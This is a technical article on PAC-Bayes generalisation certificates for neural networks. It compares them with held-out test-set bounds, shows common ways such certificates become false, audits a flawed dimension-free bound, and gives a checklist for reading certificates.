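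### The plain held-out test

The obvious alternative to a PAC-Bayes certificate is to test the network on fresh examples not used in training. If it makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its risk by 0.02 + √(ln 20/20,000), or about 3.2%, with 95% confidence. This bound needs no prior and no noise added to the weights, and it applies to the network people will use.

The Chernoff bound and the binomial tail bound are sharper test-set bounds. The Chernoff bound is the PAC-Bayes kl form without the divergence or the logarithm of m. The binomial tail bound is the largest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes or fewer would still have probability at least δ, and no other test-set bound for a loss of 0 or 1 is tighter. The table compares both bounds with the PAC-Bayes kl form when Q equals P, which makes the divergence zero.

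| Bound | 10,000 examples, 200 mistakes, 95% confidence | 18 examples, 1 mistake, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.2% | 31% |
| Chernoff | 2.4% | 24% |
| Binomial tail | 2.25% | 20% |
| PAC-Bayes kl form, Q = P | 2.6% | 35% |

Critics such as García-Pérez and colleagues see a bound with a learned prior as a more complicated test-set bound, although two of the three helped to introduce such priors in 2007. The results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues support this view. Their best CIFAR-10 certificate was 0.167, computed on about 15,000 images not used to learn the prior. The network at the centre of that prior misclassified 14.9% of the test set. If its error rate on the 15,000 images were the same, the Chernoff bound would give about 0.157 at the same confidence, for a network without noise.

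Defenders of PAC-Bayes certificates reply that a test-set bound requires withholding data from training. With a learned prior, all the examples can still train the posterior, whereas a test-set bound no longer holds if the model is retrained on the test examples. So far the gain has been small. On CIFAR-10, training the posterior after the prior hardly changed the test error. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, tried different splits on six data sets and found that the best share of the data for the prior may differ between data sets.

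Withholding data hurts most when there is little of it, and *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* tests that case on artificial two-class problems with one-dimensional inputs and 30 or 60 examples each. For each kind of bound, Foong, Bruinsma and their co-authors trained a neural network on 80,000 such problems to turn a data set into a predictor with as small a bound as possible. For the PAC-Bayes bounds, the network also learned how to build the prior from part of the data. They compared the average bounds on 1,024 new problems. Few users could tune a learner this thoroughly, but the comparison shows what each method can achieve at its best.

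With 30 examples and a prior learned from 40% of them, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was the tightest of all. But its predictor had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes predictor at the same split, so a user with 30 examples has to choose between a tighter guarantee and a more accurate predictor.

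When Q equals P, the tightest bound the standard proof can give with any choice of convex function is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial tail bound. Foong and co-authors leave open whether a different proof could give a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial tail bound when Q equals P.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares PAC-Bayes certificates computed on the full training set with test-set bounds that hold out between 0.1% and 50% of it. The certificates were tighter when the held-out share was small, by up to 0.27 on the benchmark Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test-set bound was tighter when at least about 10% was held out on these two benchmarks, and at least 1% on a third. On a fourth, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other. The largest gaps come from very small held-out sets, which few people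 would rely on, so the practical advantage of the certificates is limited to data sets where a tenth of the examples is hard to spare.

The remaining argument for PAC-Bayes is that it aims to explain generalisation. A test score shows that a network works but not why, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound ties the error to something about training, such as weights that stay near their initial values. A learned prior weakens this explanation, because most of the learning goes into the prior and the bound measures only the change from there. The bound still shows that the final weights lie close to those that part of the data would have produced, and Dziugaite and colleagues study this stability of SGD. García-Pérez and colleagues think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its current form will reveal why deep learning is so effective. Priors fixed before training give the certificates with the most explanatory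 value, but these are about 0.3 for a fully connected network on MNIST that misclassifies a tenth of the images. A plain test is the better choice for someone who only needs a reliable error rate and can spare 10,000 examples.

### How a certificate can be false

A loose certificate is still true. Mistakes in the calculation can also produce a small number that is wrong.

The worst mistake is to fit the prior to examples that the bound counts, as with the memorising prior that certified a risk of 0.020 for coin flips. In practice this happens less blatantly. Someone may stop training the prior when the error on the bound's examples is lowest, or use those examples to choose its learning rate. It is safer to reserve a small part of the prior's own data for such choices, and the 2021 study of learned priors had promising results with this method.

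Trying several prior widths and reporting the best certificate is a milder form of the same mistake. With twenty widths at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound fails can be as high as 20 × 5% = 100%, so the theory no longer guarantees anything about the best one. Dividing δ among the widths, as with the grids, fixes this and adds only 3 nats. Trying several shares of the data for the prior requires the same correction. Foong and co-authors compare several shares without it, and say that a strict certificate would require it.

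The empirical risk r(Q) is another source of error, because it has to be estimated from a sample of the networks in Q. If N sampled networks have an average error r̂, the true average satisfies kl(r̂‖r(Q)) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/N with probability at least 1−δ′, and the total failure probability becomes δ + δ′. With r̂ = 0.02 and δ′ = 0.01, r(Q) could be as high as 0.021 for the usual 150,000 samples and 0.10 for 100 samples. A certificate that uses r̂ as if it were r(Q) ignores this sampling error.

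Finally, the theorem assumes a loss with a known maximum. Suppose the loss is a million in one trial out of 10,000 and zero otherwise. The average loss is 100, but 1,000 trials miss the large loss about 90% of the time, and the empirical loss is then zero. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that typical reinforcement learning violates both this assumption and the assumption that examples are independent.

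Boroujeni and colleagues replace the unbounded cost L with C · tanh(L/γ), which is nearly proportional to L for small costs and never exceeds C. The certificate then applies to this bounded cost, in which a crash with cost 100γ counts about the same as one with cost 10γ. Herceg keeps the quadratic cost and assumes that the disturbances are Gaussian. If the real disturbances have heavier tails, that certificate can be false.

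### Auditing a dimension-free certificate

Vashishtha's October 2026 preprint, whose Gaussian baseline was vacuous for five of six MNIST networks, also gives a second bound. This bound is 8.8% to 9.4% for the three convolutional networks, the largest of which has 4.2 million weights. Its penalty does not depend on the number of weights, and the method sets no data aside. If the bound were correct, it would solve most of the problems with priors on weights.

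The construction puts the prior on data distributions instead of network weights. A Dirichlet process is a random probability distribution with a base distribution F₀ and a concentration α. Here F₀ is uniform and α = 10. After m examples, Bayes' rule gives an updated Dirichlet process that puts nearly all its probability on the observed examples. To draw a network, one draws a data distribution and trains on it. Drawing from the original process gives a prior P over networks, and drawing from the updated process gives a posterior Q. Training is a function of the data distribution, so by the data-processing inequality KL(Q‖P) ≤ D, where D is the KL divergence between the two processes.

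Vashishtha then divides the data space into K cells and computes the divergence between the two distributions of the cell probabilities. If cell k contains n_k examples and a_k = αF₀(cell k), this divergence is

D_K = ln(Γ(α+m)/Γ(α)) − Σ ln(Γ(a_k+n_k)/Γ(a_k)) + Σ n_k (ψ(a_k+n_k) − ψ(α+m)),

where Γ is the gamma function and ψ the derivative of its logarithm. The certificate uses D_K in place of KL(Q‖P).

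This step is wrong. The theorem requires D_K to be at least as large as KL(Q‖P), but the argument shows only that both are at most D. The bound D_K ≤ D follows from the data-processing inequality, since the cell probabilities contain less information than the whole distribution. Vashishtha writes in the conclusion that D is the supremum of D_K over all partitions, so a single partition gives only a lower bound on D. For a uniform F₀ on a continuous space, D is infinite, because the random distribution has no chance of giving positive probability to any particular image before the data, but gives positive probability to every training image afterwards.

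The theorem allows any measurable partition, including one with a single cell, for which all the terms in the formula cancel and D_K = 0. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is then 0.9 percentage points for every learner. This includes a learner flexible enough to fit MNIST images labelled with random digits. Each distribution drawn from the posterior process gives some weight to every training example, so the networks trained on these distributions can still memorise all the labels. Their training error is close to zero, and the theorem certifies a risk of about 0.9%. The true risk is 90%, because any prediction of a random digit is right only one time in ten.

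The experiments use 256 cells, but this does not avoid the problem. All six published certificates equal the training error plus 8.70 points, which corresponds to a D_K of about 900 nats. The cells divide the space of image features without using the labels, so random labels would leave every n_k unchanged, and a network that memorised them would receive a certificate of about 8.7%. But by the counting argument for coin-flip labels, memorising 60,000 random digits requires a divergence of about m ln 10 ≈ 138,000 nats, whatever the prior.

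The published certificates lie above the measured test errors of about 1%. This is weak support for them, because adding 8.7 points to the training error of any network that generalises well would also give a number above its test error. The risk term also appears to be the error of one ordinary trained network, although the preprint's algorithm averages over networks trained on draws from the posterior process.

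An appendix contains a version with an additional term 2Lε, where ε is the radius of the cells and L limits how fast the loss can change between nearby examples. This limit could support a valid bound, because if the loss barely changes within a cell, it is enough to estimate the probabilities of the cells. A network that memorises random labels violates the limit unless L is large. But the classification error jumps between 0 and 1, and the MNIST certificates omit the term.

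### Reading a certificate

These questions catch most of the problems above:

1. Does the certificate cover the predictor in use, or only a noisy version of it?
2. Does the loss have a maximum that someone fixed beforehand?
3. Did anything in the prior, including its widths and any pretraining data, depend on examples that the bound counts?
4. Are those examples independent, and does the empirical risk come from them alone?
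5. Is the divergence in the formula KL(Q‖P) itself, or something that is provably at least as large?
6. Does δ cover every choice from a list and every estimate from sampled networks?
7. What would the same formula give for a network that had memorised random labels?
8. What would a plain test-set bound on the same held-out examples give?

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for five simulated walking robots, froze them, and ran each for 100 episodes. They then trained noisy networks to predict each controller's return, the total reward it will collect, with later rewards counting less. The certificates limit the squared error of these predictions, with 97.5% confidence. The priors follow Wu and colleagues' recursive method, in which the first prior uses no data and each later one comes from a further part of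 the episodes.

For the better-trained controllers, the correlation between the recursive certificates and the errors on 100 new episodes was above 0.9 in almost all environments. For the least-trained controllers of the one-legged Hopper robot, it rose from 0.4 with a data-free prior to 0.65 with six recursive stages. On a simulated humanoid, six stages were about as tight as the non-recursive bounds with twice as much data. (A high correlation does not make a bound tight, since a bound that is always three times the error has a correlation of 1.)

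The certificate covers the network that predicts the return, not the controller, so a robot that reliably falls over could still have a very good certificate. The 97.5% confidence level is also approximate, because successive states in an episode depend on one another. Tasdighi and colleagues keep only some of the states, which weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it. Counting falls is a more informative way to assess whether the robot falls. If it completes 100 independent episodes without falling, the binomial tail bound limits its fall rate to 3.6% per episode at 97.5% confidence.
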